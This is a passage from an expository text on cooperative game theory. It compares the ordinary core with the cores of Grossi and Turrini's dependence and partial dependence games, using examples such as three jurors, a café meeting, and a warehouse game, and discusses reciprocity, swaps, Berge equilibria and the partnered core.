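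| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

A juror's guilty vote is dominant for each of the other two jurors, since it never lowers their payoffs and usually raises them. Neither vote is dominant for the juror who casts it. If both others vote guilty, the juror does better by voting innocent (4 instead of 3), but if only one does, the juror does better by voting guilty (2 instead of 1).

So the jurors can agree only on a unanimous guilty vote, with each controlling the next juror's vote. No smaller coalition has power in the dependence game, because the jurors left out could not complete the agreement. The grand coalition can object whenever fewer than two jurors vote guilty, since everyone then gets at most 1 and could get 3. If exactly two vote guilty, the third gets 4 and won't join the objection. The core therefore contains four outcomes, the unanimous guilty vote and the three with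 a single innocent vote.

Grossi and Turrini analyze this game differently because they treat the unanimous innocent vote as a dominant-strategy equilibrium. In their version, jurors 2 and 3 can overturn it by voting guilty while juror 1 still votes innocent. But voting innocent isn't dominant for juror 1, so the agreement they describe does not exist. Turrini (2011) notes in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence* that voting innocent is not dominant, yet a later example in the same thesis relies on its being dominant.

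Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games* also defines a partial dependence game, in which coalitions can use only partial agreements. These agreements cover only some of the agents and leave the others free to do anything. Jurors 2 and 3 can then overturn the innocent vote by swapping controls and voting guilty, which gets each of them at least 2 whatever juror 1 does.

### How the cores compare

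The ordinary core here uses alpha-effectivity, so a coalition can object only with a plan that works whatever the outsiders do. Four games show how it compares with the other two:

| Game | Ordinary core | Core of the dependence game | Core of the partial dependence game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of favours | Both help | Both help | Both help |
| Three jurors | At most one innocent vote | The same | The same |
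| Two friends, two cafés | The two meetings | All four outcomes | All four outcomes |
| Chore and window | Window whole, chore done or not | Window whole, chore not done | Window whole, chore done or not |

In the café game, two friends want to meet and don't mind where. Neither café is a dominant choice for either friend, because the better choice depends on where the other goes. There are no agreements, so no coalition can object to any outcome, and the dependence core includes the outcomes in which the friends miss each other. In the ordinary game, they would arrange to meet. Grossi and Turrini use this game to prove that the dependence core can contain outcomes that the ordinary core excludes.

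The paper uses another small game to prove that the dependence core can also lose outcomes. The example of the chore and the window from an earlier section shows the same effect. In the ordinary core, agent 2's threat to break agent 1's window can keep agent 1 doing the chore, even though agent 2 has no reason to carry it out. In the dependence game, agent 2 can act only as part of an agreement, and no agreement includes breaking the window, so agent 1 can safely stop.

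A coalition can bring about in the ordinary game anything it can bring about with a partial agreement. The partial dependence game can therefore remove objections but not add any, so its core always contains the ordinary core and may be larger.

The extra outcomes can be ones that a single agent would refuse. Turrini also defines a version with transferable utility, in which a coalition's "negotiated value" is the highest total it can guarantee through a partial agreement, or zero if it has none. Suppose the jurors' payoffs were money they could share:

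| Coalition | Ordinary worth | Negotiated value |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 1 | 0 |
| Two jurors | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 9 | 9 |

The allocation (5, 4, 0) is in the core of the negotiated game because every pair gets at least 4. But juror 3 would block this allocation in the ordinary game, where it could guarantee itself 1 by voting innocent. The rule prevents this objection because juror 3 has no dominant vote. A coalition may lose all its negotiated value by admitting a new member, if the larger group then has no agreement.

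### What counts as a return favour

The do-ut-des test and the theory of swaps also differ on which arrangements are reciprocal. Turrini says the test concerns only the burden an agent bears and is not meant to correspond to reciprocity in games.

Suppose node b stores a file for node a, and nothing a can do affects b. The do-ut-des test rejects this arrangement as a gift. In Grossi and Turrini's theory the arrangement is reciprocal, because the definition of dependence allows ties. Everything a does is equally good for b, so b also depends on a. The core of the dependence game still excludes the gift, since b can object by keeping control of its own storage and not storing the file.

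Turrini mentions that one could require a strict best response instead. That would exclude the gift, but it would also exclude some good exchanges. One is the version of the piano example in which neighbour 1 repays each lifter with a favour. Only neighbour 1 benefits from the lifting, and a swap can give neighbour 1 control of only one of the two lifters. The other lifter's work is then controlled by someone who doesn't care about it. Turrini leaves this kind of dependence as an open problem, while the do-ut-des test handles it with a joint arrow.

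### A filter or a rule

If the agents can sign any contract, the analyst should use reciprocity only as a filter. The right answer is the core of the original game, and the analyst can check whether the filter has changed it. For example, two friends who can phone each other can agree on a café even if the agreement isn't an exchange of favours.

Reciprocity is appropriate as a rule when swaps are the only way to cooperate. Two laboratories might be unable to enforce a contract but able to exchange computer passwords. Each could then run its own jobs on the other's machine without relying on a promise. The ordinary core test would also count joint plans that the laboratories cannot carry out.

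The analyst has to check that the agents can hand over control and cannot take it back at will. How much they hand over also matters, because a swap transfers all of an agent's actions, and Turrini points out that agents with many actions may want to lend only some. If an agent can always refuse to take part, the analyst should add that refusal as an objection in the partial dependence game, even if the agent has no dominant action. In the jurors' negotiated game, this raises each juror's own value from 0 to 1, which removes (5, 4, 0).

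Neither use of reciprocity shows that an agreement is desirable. Turrini's example is *Strangers on a Train*, in which one man proposes to another that each commit the murder the other wants. In Turrini's version, each man gets 2 if they do nothing and 8 if they exchange murders. The exchange is an undominated agreement, so it is in the core. Turrini therefore develops a logic in which a regulator can mark some outcomes as violations and forbid the agreements that lead to them.

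### Related ideas

Swapping payoffs has the same effect as swapping controls. Bill could stay on his own horse and ride as if he wanted Joe to win, instead of riding Joe's horse. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) generalises this by letting each player put any positive or negative weight on each player's payoff. An index measures how far the weights that support an outcome are mutual. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 0.66 for positive reciprocity, and mutual defection scores 0.66 for negative reciprocity (shared hostility).

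However, De Luca misstates the theorem about swaps. He requires a reciprocal outcome to be an equilibrium under every rotation of a ring, including the one that leaves all players acting for themselves. Mutual cooperation fails that condition. Grossi and Turrini's theorem requires only one suitable swap.

In a Berge equilibrium, agents act for all the others instead of for one neighbour in a ring. With two players the ideas coincide, and *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (2018) notes that Berge equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of the game with the payoffs swapped. It also gives a three-player game that has no Berge equilibrium, even if players can randomise. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) uses the horsemen's trick to study what a designer can achieve by choosing the rules of a game. It swaps two agents' sets of possible messages to prove that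 rules for Berge players can implement the same goals as rules for Nash players.

Reciprocity can also help choose among allocations that are already in the core. In *The partnered core of a game with side payments*, Reny, Winter and Wooders keep only the core allocations in which no agent needs another without being needed in return. The corner (60, 50, 10) of the original warehouse game fails this test. Firm 1 can get its 60 only in a coalition that includes firm 3, because firms 1 and 2 would need 110 and can make only 80. Firm 3 doesn't need firm 1, because it can get its 10 with firm 2. At (50, 40, 30), no pair can make as much as its members receive, so all three firms need one another. Reny and colleagues prove that allocations in the interior of the core always pass. In the warehouse game, only interior allocations pass, because at every point on the triangle's edge some firm needs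 another that doesn't need it.
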